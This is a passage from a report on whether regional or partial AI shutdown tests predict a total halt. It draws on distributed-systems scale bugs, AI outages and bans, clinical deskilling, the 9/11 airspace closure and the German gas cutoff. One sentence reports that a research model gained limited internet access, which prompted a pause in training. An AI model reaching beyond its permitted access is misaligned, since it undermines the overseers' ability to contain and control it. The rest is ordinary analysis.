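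AWS's customer support centre successfully switched to its fallback in another region, but one component then began giving wrong answers about customers' accounts, so the centre turned legitimate users away. Its designers had prepared for that component to give no answer, but not for a wrong one. The support centre would have passed a test that only switched the component off.

Shutting down any region except Northern Virginia would not have exposed the Redshift defect, however often AWS repeated the test. If organisers of a rolling test suspect that one region supplies the others, they should therefore test that region early and watch the rest of the country while they do it.

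### How many failures need a large system?

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) offer the best evidence in favour of small tests in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data, and worked out how many machines a tester would need to reproduce each one.

| Machines needed | All 198 failures | The 48 catastrophic failures |
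|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 2 or fewer | 84% | 86% |
| 3 or fewer | 98% | 98% |

Most of the catastrophic failures, meaning those that affected all or most users, didn't need a large system to occur. Only one of the 198 failures needed more than ten machines. It occurred when more than 1,024 clients connected to a database at once, which exceeded an operating system limit and made the whole cluster hang.

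In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a minor error and then handled it badly. Some of the error-handling code was empty, or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. People also write the fallback for AI once and rarely use it, so a test in a single office could catch many such faults.

However, it is much easier to reproduce a failure than to find it. Yuan's group started from reports that described what had gone wrong. Most of the failures needed at least two events, usually in a particular order. If a sequence has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on any machine on any day, the chance of it occurring somewhere that day is 0.3 per cent with three machines and 63 per cent with a thousand. The failure will seem to occur only in large systems, although three machines are enough to produce it. Repeated small tests would eventually find it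 too, which is a good reason to run a rolling test more than once.

*Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) identifies 38 bugs whose symptoms typically appear only in large deployments, some with more than 200 machines. A follow-up paper, *ScaleCheck*, raised the count to 55, all reported from deployments of 100 to 1,900 machines. Forty were in routines such as starting up, removing a machine or recovering from a fault. Users read and write data constantly, but they need these routines less often, so a bug in one can go unnoticed for years.

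The two sets of findings are compatible. Yuan's group took a random sample from 17,216 reports and measured what share of failures needed many machines, whereas Leesatapornwongsa's group collected only failures that did. If one in 198 of those reports described a failure that needed a very large system, there would be about 87 such failures, at least as many as Leesatapornwongsa's group collected. Chance alone makes that estimate very uncertain, and anything from two to nearly 500 would be consistent with the sample.

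Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so counting them doesn't measure the harm. Suppose shutting down a country's AI would expose 100 faults. Ninety-eight of them each disrupt one region for a day, while the other two appear only in a total halt and each disrupt all ten regions for a week. The 98 small faults cause 98 region-days of disruption and the two large ones cause 140, so small tests could find 98 per cent of the faults and still miss more than half of the harm.

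### A bug that grows with the cube

Cassandra is a database that spreads its data over a "ring" of many machines without a central controller. Each machine tracks which of the others are working and which data they hold by "gossiping", or sending and receiving short updates every second. The *ScaleCheck* study describes a bug that appeared when an operator started a large ring from scratch.

1. Each machine sends out its current picture of the ring.
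2. A machine that receives an update compares it with its own picture. During a first start almost everything is new, and the work grows with the cube of the number of machines.
3. In a large ring, one update takes longer to process than the time until the next one arrives, so updates pile up.
4. The machine keeps passing on old news because it hasn't read the recent updates.
5. Other machines hear nothing new about a healthy machine and conclude that it is dead.
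6. The delayed news arrives, they mark it as alive again, and the process repeats.

While other machines wrongly consider a machine dead, users may be unable to reach its data. In a real test with 256 machines, the researchers saw about 2,000 of these mistakes.

Some invented timings show why small tests miss the bug. Suppose a ring of 50 machines takes a hundredth of a second to process an update, and one update arrives each second.

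| Machines | Time per update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 seconds | No symptoms |
| 100 | 0.08 seconds | No symptoms |
| 200 | 0.64 seconds | No symptoms |
| 400 | 5.12 seconds | About 48 updates behind after one minute |

The limit is about 232 machines, so tests at 50, 100 or 200 would show no false deaths. But testers who timed the updates would find that they took eight times as long each time the number of machines doubled, and could predict the failure at 400. A planner gets the same advantage by recording how many relief staff a region borrowed, rather than just whether it passed.

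Predictions of this kind are harder with real software. Cassandra's developers tried to do the calculation for this bug and failed, partly because they had given the gossip system many jobs outside its original design. The code responsible was more than a thousand lines long and spread across several parts of the program. The developers had fixed an earlier bug, which occurred when an operator removed a machine, by reducing the work from roughly the cube of the number of machines to roughly the square. Soon afterwards, a new feature made each physical machine count as 256 virtual ones, and the fix was no longer enough.

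Rings that grew a few machines at a time ran different code, so a company could expand to hundreds of machines without trouble and encounter the startup bug only if it had to start them all together. A rolling AI test also leaves a simultaneous restart untested, because each region restarts while the rest of the country is still working.

### Imitating a large system on one machine

Renting hundreds of computers to look for such bugs is expensive, so the researchers ran hundreds of copies of the software on one. At first this gave misleading results, because the copies fell behind simply from competing for the same processor. When the researchers imitated 256 machines to reproduce the startup bug, the software wrongly declared machines dead 21,000 times instead of about 2,000.

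The researchers solved this by skipping most of the calculations. In a preliminary run, their tool records the input, output and duration of each heavy calculation, along with the order in which messages arrive. In later runs, each copy waits for the recorded time and then uses the recorded output. Waiting takes almost no processing power, so hundreds of copies can wait at once. The other copies receive the same output after the same delay, so skipping the calculation makes no difference to them.

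Stuardo's group used this method to run up to 512 copies on a PC with 16 processor cores. They reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones. The preliminary run for the startup bug took two hours, and each repeat took 15 minutes, so a developer could try several fixes in a day.

A second tool helped the researchers decide where to look. It added machines one at a time, up to about 30, and recorded which lists inside the program grew longer. Thirty machines were far too few to produce any symptoms, but enough to show which calculations would slow down in a bigger system. The tool flagged 131 places in Cassandra. The researchers still had to judge which ones mattered, because a calculation that grows slowly but waits for a disk can do more harm than a faster-growing one that doesn't.

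The method runs the real code, so it can find mistakes that a simplified model would leave out. But the recorded answers become useless if developers redesign the calculation, and replaying them works only because a program given the same input will produce the same answer. A test of society could likewise combine real offices with simulated ones, but a clerk may not process a form exactly as she did in the recording.

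### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some of the worst outages would barely appear in the bug studies, because they can happen without a software bug. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), by Nathan Bronson and three colleagues, describes systems that become overloaded after a temporary shock and stay overloaded after it has passed. The cause is often a feature that normally makes the system more reliable, such as automatically repeating unanswered requests.

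A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second might normally receive 700. Senders who get no answer within a second stop waiting and resend their request once. If the service stops for half a second, it clears the queue before anyone resends. If it stops for ten seconds, about 7,000 requests are waiting when it comes back, and most of their senders have stopped waiting for those answers. While the service works through these old requests, every new request also waits too long and is resent, so the service now receives 1,400 requests a second. The queue keeps growing even though the original fault is gone and user demand hasn't risen.

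The same service would recover by itself at any rate below 500 requests a second. At 400, for example, it would receive only 800 even if every request were repeated. Between 500 and 1,000, it looks healthy and has spare capacity, but a large enough shock can leave it overloaded even after the shock ends. A test on a quiet day, or with a very short interruption, would not reveal this. Engineers who know about the repeated requests can calculate the danger in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. Bronson's group considered protecting against unknown kinds of metastable failure an open problem.

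Amazon's October 2025 outage included a failure that depended on scale. A management system keeps a "lease" on each physical server in the region and must renew it regularly, using Amazon's database service, DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired. When it came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue, which Amazon calls "congestive collapse".

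Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this recovery. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting new work and restarting the management computers, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. But the delay had created a backlog in the system that connects new servers to the network, which in turn disrupted the system that checks whether servers are healthy. Customers could not launch new servers normally until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after engineers repaired the original fault. If only a few hundred leases had expired, the management system would probably have renewed them without anyone noticing. Amazon already tested its systems at scale, and has now promised to test this recovery as well.

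*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) found the same problem at other companies, studying 22 cases from the public reports of large and small organisations. Companies tend to publish reports on their most serious outages, so these cases don't show how common metastable failures are among outages in general.

The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) praised the work of Bronson's group but thought it overstated how new the idea was, because people in health care and operations research have long known about similar problems. One could occur after an AI outage if residents whose applications are late ring the planning office, clerks answer the phone instead of processing applications, and the added delays lead more residents to ring. Organisers of a partial test should therefore keep measuring after the AI returns, until the queues are back to normal.

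### Where a society differs from a data centre

When a data centre fails, its work usually goes to other computers running the same software, but when AI is shut down, its work goes to people, who may be slower, out of practice or better at some parts of the job. So even a company with a perfect record of storms and evacuations has mostly shown that it can move work between machines. The computer cases are therefore a better guide to hidden dependencies and crowded restarts than to how well people would do the work.

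Computers also tend to fail together because they are copies of one another. A faulty configuration crashed Google's systems around the world almost simultaneously. Two county planning offices have different staff, habits and filing systems, so a mistake in one may never occur in the other. They may also deal with only a few partners, whereas every machine in a Cassandra ring has to keep track of every other. Their work is therefore unlikely to grow with the cube of the number of offices, unless they all have to send each other daily updates.

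Amazon's engineers recovered from their overload by restarting computers and discarding the waiting work, which the software could then request again. Society would find a backlog harder to clear. A hospital, for example, can postpone some appointments, but its patients still need care. It can also ask people to stay away unless their need is urgent, and the public may comply, whereas software that retries automatically would keep sending requests.

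Internet companies also have far more control over their tests than a government would. Google staffs a command centre with experts who know about every test in progress and can reverse one that goes wrong. It can require teams to take part and to repair what broke, then repeat the same test the next year. A government would need the cooperation of thousands of private firms, many of which would rather not reveal their weaknesses. Google can also assure its engineers in its guidance that an outage typically puts no one in physical danger, but the organisers of a hospital test could not give that assurance.

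## What do real partial withdrawals of AI show?

Bans and outages serve as unplanned partial shutdown tests. They reveal more about how people manage without AI than drills at internet companies do, because they take AI services away from real users, often with little warning.

| Episode | What people lost | How long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, April 2023 | ChatGPT | About four weeks | GitHub Copilot, or ChatGPT through a foreign connection |
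| 4 June 2024 | ChatGPT, and for a time Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT: about seven hours, in two spells | Software that other companies had built on OpenAI's models |
| Chinese entrance exams, June 2025 and June 2026 | Answers to photographed questions | The exam period | Typed questions |
| China, July 2026 | Custom chatbot characters and assistants | Permanently | Ordinary chat |
| 3 September 2026 | Claude, Grok and ChatGPT | Up to three and a half hours | Smaller suppliers and downloaded models |
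| US government, 2026 | Claude | Still barred in mid-November | Rival companies' models |
| New York City and Los Angeles schools | Generative AI for pupils | Announced in September 2026 | AI at home |

### Programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded. Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the ban to measure how losing ChatGPT affected programmers. They used the public, timed record of users' work on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They took the change in Italian activity after the ban and subtracted the change in neighbouring countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed activity equally in all the countries, such as a quiet week across Europe.

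*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. The fall was in releases (finished versions of a program for others to download), and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day about 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the ban cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity showed no clear change.

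The economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 programmers instead of about 8,000. It found no clear effect on overall output, but Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that people file about a program. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, almost a third of the 1.4 per cent average.

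Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In their first two working days without it, they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down, though ChatGPT may instead have distracted them. The measure of experience is rough, since anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later counts as less experienced, even if they had been programming for twenty years.

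The two papers study the same ban, yet one suggests a brief crisis and the other a small, mixed effect. Releases are rare, and researchers who track several measures for two days can easily find one that moved by chance. The organisers of a county's one-day AI shutdown test could make the same mistake in either direction unless they choose their main measures beforehand.

### How leakage shrinks the measured effect

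Many Italians looked for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of Italian searches for VPNs was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected without the ban. Over that week, about 9 per cent more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to a network that hides users' locations. Many companies prohibit such tools, so people may have evaded the ban more at home than at work.

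*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, explains that this leakage makes the measured effect too small, because researchers who can't identify the evaders average them together with the people who lost ChatGPT. If losing ChatGPT cut a person's output by 20 per cent and 40 per cent of users evaded the ban, researchers would measure a fall of only 12 per cent.

Switching to another AI causes a similar problem. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore stress that they measured the loss of ChatGPT, not of every AI coding tool. They had no data on which tools each programmer used, so how much this could matter can only be illustrated with an invented example.

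Suppose 100 workers lose their usual AI. Thirty evade the block and lose nothing, 50 switch to another AI and lose 5 per cent of their output, and 20 do without and lose 40 per cent:

average loss = (30 × 0 + 50 × 5 + 20 × 40) / 100 = 10.5 per cent

In a total halt, the other 80 would also have to do without AI. If they fared like the 20, the average loss would be 40 per cent, almost four times as large. They might fare worse, because the people who go to the trouble of finding another AI probably need it most.

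The removal of Claude from American government work in 2026 was mostly a change of supplier, since offices that lost Claude could turn to other companies' models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had sought assurances that the government wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the disruption. Even good measurements could mislead about a total halt, because much of the disruption from changing suppliers comes from approving and testing the new model, which nobody would have to do in a halt.

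In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. Pupils who can't use a chatbot in class can still use one at home, so homework would be a poor measure of how children learn without AI.

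OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its public services kept running, so no customer needed a fallback and the pause did not test living without AI.

### Did ChatGPT's users overload its rivals?

People can switch to another AI only if its supplier has enough spare capacity to serve them. ChatGPT failed twice within half a day in June 2024, and during the second failure Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also went down. People switching from ChatGPT may have overwhelmed both services.

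OpenAI (2024) traced its own failures to a database that became unreachable under surges of traffic from the service managing connections to it. The first failure lasted from 11:49 p.m. Pacific time on 3 June until 4:10 a.m., and the second from 7:14 a.m. until 10:07 a.m. Restarting the main database server didn't help. Engineers eventually blocked all traffic to ChatGPT, switched to a backup database and let users back in gradually. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models, kept working, so losing access to those models wouldn't explain Perplexity's failure.

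There is some evidence that users moved from ChatGPT to its rivals. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed Perplexity's trouble to a surge in requests, and TechCrunch's *AI apocalypse?* also suggested overflow from ChatGPT as a possible cause. DailyAI reported a 60 per cent spike in searches for ChatGPT alternatives.

However, Claude was back by 9:10 a.m. and Perplexity returned at around the same time, almost an hour before ChatGPT did. If displaced ChatGPT users had caused the failures, most of them should still have been looking for an alternative then, although the two companies may have added capacity or turned some people away. ChatGPT's longer overnight failure covered the working morning in Europe, yet Tech Newsday mentions no trouble at Claude or Perplexity during it. The 60 per cent rise in searches for alternatives is also weak evidence without a figure for how many people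 usually search for them. It is plausible that displaced users caused Perplexity's failure, but the evidence that they caused Claude's is mainly its timing.

Overflow is a serious possibility even if it didn't happen that day. Suppose that of every 100 AI users, 80 use one service and five use a smaller rival. If a tenth of the 80 try the rival during an outage, its users increase from five to 13, or by 160 per cent. If only one county, with a hundredth of the country's users, loses the big service, the same behaviour increases the rival's users by just 1.6 per cent. Counties tested one at a time could therefore all pass by switching supplier, but the same plan could fail if the whole country lost its main supplier on one day.

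### Three suppliers in one morning

On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services failed within an hour and a half of each other. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to be down at once. The table combines times from WIRED and Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
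|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 7:43 a.m. | Fix at 8:17 a.m., incident closed at 9:55 a.m. | A routing error |

Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no acknowledgement from Google.

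Claude and Grok may have failed together because they shared a data centre. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of those partners and rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). The two failures came seven minutes apart, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and has not named an outside supplier. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause.

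ChatGPT's failure is harder to connect to the other two. Tauschek raises the possibility that people and software moved from the failed services to the remaining ones, increasing the load on them. But OpenAI blamed its own routing and applied a fix while Claude and Grok were still down.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's part in the 3 September outages. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* cites the companies' own figures, which show that over 90 days ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent, so they were down for about eight and 13 hours respectively. If the two failed independently, both would be down for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or roughly three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September they overlapped for at least 34 minutes, as much as independent failures would produce in about three years. Faults probably cluster in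 working hours, when engineers change software and demand is high, which would make overlaps more common than if faults were spread evenly.

The possible link between Claude and Grok matters more for a planner. A hospital that uses Claude and keeps Grok as its backup might believe it has two independent suppliers, but it could lose both at once if they ran in the same data centre. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer, now makes more than half its money from renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google. AI supply is therefore more concentrated than the number of brands suggests. It is unclear how much more, since SpaceX's revenue doesn't show what share of Claude's or Gemini's requests its computers handle.

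Cloud outages in 2025 also revealed shared suppliers. In June, Google Cloud copied an update with blank fields around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, stored some essential data with an outside supplier that failed at the same time. According to Tauschek, Cloudflare lost several services for almost two and a half hours, including its service for running AI models. Amazon's outage that October disrupted ChatGPT.

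A cloud outage can be harder on an office than an AI halt because it can also take down the login system and stored files. Clerks then can't open the forms they need for the fallback. The resulting disruption may therefore reflect the office's dependence on the cloud more than its dependence on AI.

### When competitors switch off the same feature

Some Chinese companies have withdrawn AI features by arrangement, which makes it harder for users to switch to a competitor's tool. In June 2025, several disabled tools that answer photographed questions during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, so that candidates couldn't submit pictures of the paper. They did so again in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Customer service staff for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao said it would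 work normally except for photographed questions and similar functions, according to a report on 新浪网, *高考期间AI工具将禁用”？* (2026). 张, 林 and 张 (2026) described the restrictions as a consensus among several platforms, not a blanket ban, in *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”，技术首先要守护公平！*.

This was close to a national withdrawal of one function, answering photographed questions. Users couldn't simply switch to another participating app, as an Italian programmer could move from ChatGPT to Copilot. But they could still type their questions, and the companies had arranged the restrictions to keep the exam fair, so they had little reason to measure what people not taking the exam lost. The episode shows that competitors can coordinate a nationwide switch-off with notice, but it provides very little evidence about how people cope without AI.

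A month later, Chinese companies permanently removed another feature. New rules on chatbots that offer sustained emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen disabled the characters and assistants that users had built. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the rules did not apply to workplace agents and that users protested about losing their chat histories. Doubao planned to keep the old data available until 15 October, while Qwen's users would lose their settings and past conversations.

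Lost chat histories could also disrupt office work. If a planning clerk keeps her notes on each application in a chatbot, she loses both the assistant and the notes during a halt. A one-day test would hardly show this, but in a halt of several weeks she would have to ask applicants to explain everything again.

### Skills that fade while AI does the work

Even a clerk with all her notes may work less well without AI than she did before she had it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three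 months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before they began using AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients they examined without it afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined. The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But these doctors were experienced and had used AI for only a few months, whereas doctors who train with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to return to.

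A regional test could easily miss a loss like this. A hospital without AI might complete every colonoscopy scheduled for the day and record a pass, because nobody would yet know about the missed growths. To detect it, the organisers would need to measure the quality of the work as well as the amount. They would also need many patients, since a single county might examine only a few dozen people in a day.

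The Polish doctors got worse without AI, while the less experienced Italian programmers got better. These results are compatible because ChatGPT was poor at programming in early 2023, and a novice who stopped pasting in its mistakes could save time. It had also been public for only four months, so few programmers had had time to lose their skills. Neither result is strong evidence of how a programmer in 2026 who hands whole tasks to AI agents would manage without them. Tauschek points out that an agent that fails partway through a job can leave incomplete changes behind. Someone then has to work out what the agent had already done before they can finish the job by hand.

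### What comes to light first, and what nobody has tried

Outages can reveal uses of AI that nobody has declared, such as a language model behind a hospital's rota software. Reports from users can also show wider patterns of use. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), the testing company Ookla found that reports of trouble with Microsoft's Copilot clustered on weekdays, a sign that people rely on it at work. Any organisation can easily collect similar evidence by asking its staff after each outage which programs stopped.

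There are plenty of outages to learn from. Ookla counted 51 days of serious AI disruption in early 2026, 39 of them at Claude, which was growing quickly. But complaint counts are a poor measure of harm. Soon after Italy banned ChatGPT, programmers there protested online that it had become essential to their daily routine, and Chinese users who lost their chatbot characters also objected quickly. A patient whose appointment letter arrives late may never learn that an AI outage delayed it, and so would not complain about the outage.

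The episodes show less about slow manual procedures. The drop in closed issues suggests that Italian programmers took longer to make routine fixes, but most outages end before an organisation has to switch to its fallback. A clerk who loses Claude for three hours can tidy her files until it returns, so her manager may learn how long it takes to notice the outage and find the paper forms, but not whether the office could use them for a week.

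Nobody appears to have withdrawn every AI service from even one large town for a week. Italy went without ChatGPT for a month but kept Copilot. The failures of September 2026 ended by lunchtime in California and did not affect downloaded models. None of these episodes deliberately removed the older systems that score card payments for fraud or forecast electricity demand. None lasted long enough, across enough suppliers, to make hospitals, banks and councils compete for the same relief staff.

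## Could a total halt go better than partial tests suggest?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that a total halt would be harder than a partial test. But a small test is harder in some ways, because its participants have to keep up with a country that still has AI.

A county planning office might handle 100 applications a day with AI and 80 without it. During a regional test, architects elsewhere still draft their plans with AI, so 100 applications a day keep arriving. The queue grows by 20 a day and the office fails. In a total halt the architects would slow down too, and if only 75 applications a day arrived, the office would cope.

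Competition can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose a county's firms lose 10 per cent of their sales on the day of a test, but four-fifths of those sales go to firms in the next county. The country as a whole loses only the remaining fifth. In a total halt the rivals would be slow as well, so fewer customers would leave. Courts could extend every deadline, and people might be more patient about a late letter if they all knew why it was late.

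A government in an emergency can also ration services, suspend rules and call up retired staff, which it would be unlikely to do for a one-day drill. Staff may also work much longer hours. In the invented country where 700 people had to do the work of 1,000, the shortage would disappear if the public went without 15 per cent of that work and the 700 worked about a fifth longer.

### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

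At 9:45 a.m. on 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all of the roughly 4,500 aircraft over the country to land. Controllers normally send about 20 aircraft an hour to new destinations. That morning they rerouted more than 1,100 in the first 15 minutes, 220 times the usual rate (Levin, 2002, *For air traffic controllers, a historic achievement*). Almost three-quarters of the aircraft landed within an hour. By 12:16 p.m. no commercial or private flights remained in US airspace (Dwyre, 2021, *Shutting Down the Sky*).

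The FAA had not rehearsed this. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, reported that staff at the national command centre had improvised, and that the first order to stop traffic was regional and came from New York. They also had some luck. Levin points out that the weather was excellent and that most of the West Coast's morning flights hadn't taken off. By late afternoon, 7,500 aircraft could have been in the air.

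Canada helped by telling 270 flights over the Atlantic to turn back and accepting 224 others, which carried more than 33,000 passengers, according to Cader's *Four Days in September*, published by the Canadian transport department. Controllers turned back only the flights with enough fuel to return. The rest had to land somewhere, so North America could not safely have closed all its airports at once.

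Cader's account also supports the idea that people try harder in an emergency. Civil servants striking outside the department's headquarters that morning went back to work as soon as they understood what had happened. The department usually needs two years to process a set of security regulations, but it processed ten sets in two weeks, at about six hours each. In Gander, a Newfoundland town of about 10,000 people, residents took in many of the 6,656 people who arrived on 38 aircraft. Many FAA staff worked 14 to 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for the next 45 days, a schedule that the organisers of a drill could not ask for.

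But while demand for flights stopped, demand for other services rose sharply. Security staff at Stephenville, another Newfoundland airport, normally screened about 37 passengers a day and suddenly had more than 1,700. National television broadcast the transport department's phone number for airlines, and calls peaked at about 5,000 a day. An AI halt could likewise bring a planning office fewer applications and a bank's telephone staff far more calls.

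The main weakness of the comparison is that air traffic controllers had to stop a service, whereas most organisations in a total halt would have to keep providing one. Once an aircraft had landed, its passengers could wait or find another way home, but a hospital that loses its AI still has patients to treat. Restarting the flights took longer than stopping them. The FAA began restarting them two days later, "a little at a time", according to a memo quoted by Dwyre, and FlightGlobal expected departures to take days to approach their normal 40,000 a day.

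### Grounding flights by appointment

The United States and Canada had grounded their civil aircraft three times before, in planned exercises called Sky Shield. Their joint air defence command, NORAD, wanted empty skies so bombers could play Soviet attackers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, the groundings lasted six hours in September 1960, 12 hours in October 1961 and five and a half hours in September 1962.

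The longest exercise delayed or cancelled 2,900 flights and cost an estimated $1 million, according to Popravak's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961*. That is about $345 a flight in 1961 dollars. Los Angeles airport held an open day for 40,000 visitors, and workers used the lull to finish installing a new control tower. Airlines had about eight weeks' notice of the first exercise, and afterwards they asked for later ones to be held on a holiday weekend with at least 90 days' notice. A whole continent can evidently do without a service quite comfortably if the interruption is short, everyone knows the date and most customers can travel the next day.

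The air defences, which had to keep working during the exercises, did much worse. NORAD concluded in a secret report that the defences would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the bombers.

The 1962 exercise also included a small rehearsal for what happened in 2001. The Air Force launched 319 training jets from unannounced places, and controllers had to land them at civil airports. The last one in Canada was down after 49 minutes and the last in the United States after 72. A planner could have used this result to make two very different forecasts for 4,500 aircraft. If the number of landings that controllers could manage per minute was the limit, the time would grow with the number of aircraft:

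72 minutes × 4,500 / 319 = about 1,016 minutes, or 17 hours

If the limit was the time each aircraft needed to reach a suitable airport, 4,500 aircraft would take no longer to land than 319 did, and the sky would be clear in 72 minutes. In 2001 it took about 150 minutes, so the first forecast was nearly seven times too long and this one was less than half the real time. The comparison is rough because airports, radar and aircraft had changed in the intervening 39 years. Still, a forecast based on a small test can be far too pessimistic if the planner wrongly assumes that a resource is already fully used.

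NORAD planned a fourth Sky Shield for 1963, but the bomber command objected that smaller regional simulations gave better and cheaper training. Controllers soon stopped practising how to clear the sky, and by 2001 the procedure was long forgotten, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Day Nobody Flew* (2006).

### The German gas debate

The halt in flights lasted only a few days. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a better guide to a long interruption, because factories and homes had to keep running. Experts also published numerical forecasts beforehand, which is rare.

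More than half of Germany's gas came from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many business leaders feared that if the supply stopped, less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine and worse hospital care. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, expected firms and households to adapt, and forecast "substantial but manageable" losses. Several other forecasts were much worse. The table includes forecasts from the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank), the IMK (a think tank funded by trade unions) and Prognos (whose study a business association paid for). It also includes *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, which calculated the loss both with and without easy replacements for Russian gas.

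| Forecast | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues | 0.5–3% |
| Bundesbank | 5.1% |
| IMK | 6% |
| *Economic consequences*, gas hard to replace | 3.2–8%, plus 2–4% from weaker demand |
| *Economic consequences*, gas easy to replace | 1.2–3%, plus 2–4% from weaker demand |
| Prognos | 12.7% |

Russia cut the gas flow sharply from June 2022 and stopped its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the forecasts with what followed. German GDP fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then barely changed for three quarters. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20 per cent less gas than usual, with industry down 26 per cent and households 17 per cent. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals dropped by almost 20 per cent, but other industrial output declined only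 slightly, and the feared cascade did not happen.

Moll and Schularick had helped write the optimistic forecast, so they were partly evaluating their own work. The forecasts also compared Germany with how it would have done if it had kept its Russian gas, so the fall in GDP doesn't measure the loss directly. But a 12 per cent loss would be right only if the economy had otherwise been on course to grow by about 12 per cent, which nobody believes. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on the paper, agreed that the early estimate had held up but stressed that the German economy was struggling.

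Bachmann's group was right mainly because firms found substitutes. The chemicals company BASF, for example, cut ammonia production in Germany, made more at its plants abroad and imported it. A factory manager may be right that the factory can't run without gas, but the country can still import what the factory used to make. A partial AI test could mislead in the same way if organisers judge how the whole country would cope by looking at offices that have no substitute for AI.

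Moll and colleagues illustrate the value of substitutes with a simple formula, which can be written as:

output = (α × g^(1 − 1/σ) + 1 − α)^(1 / (1 − 1/σ))

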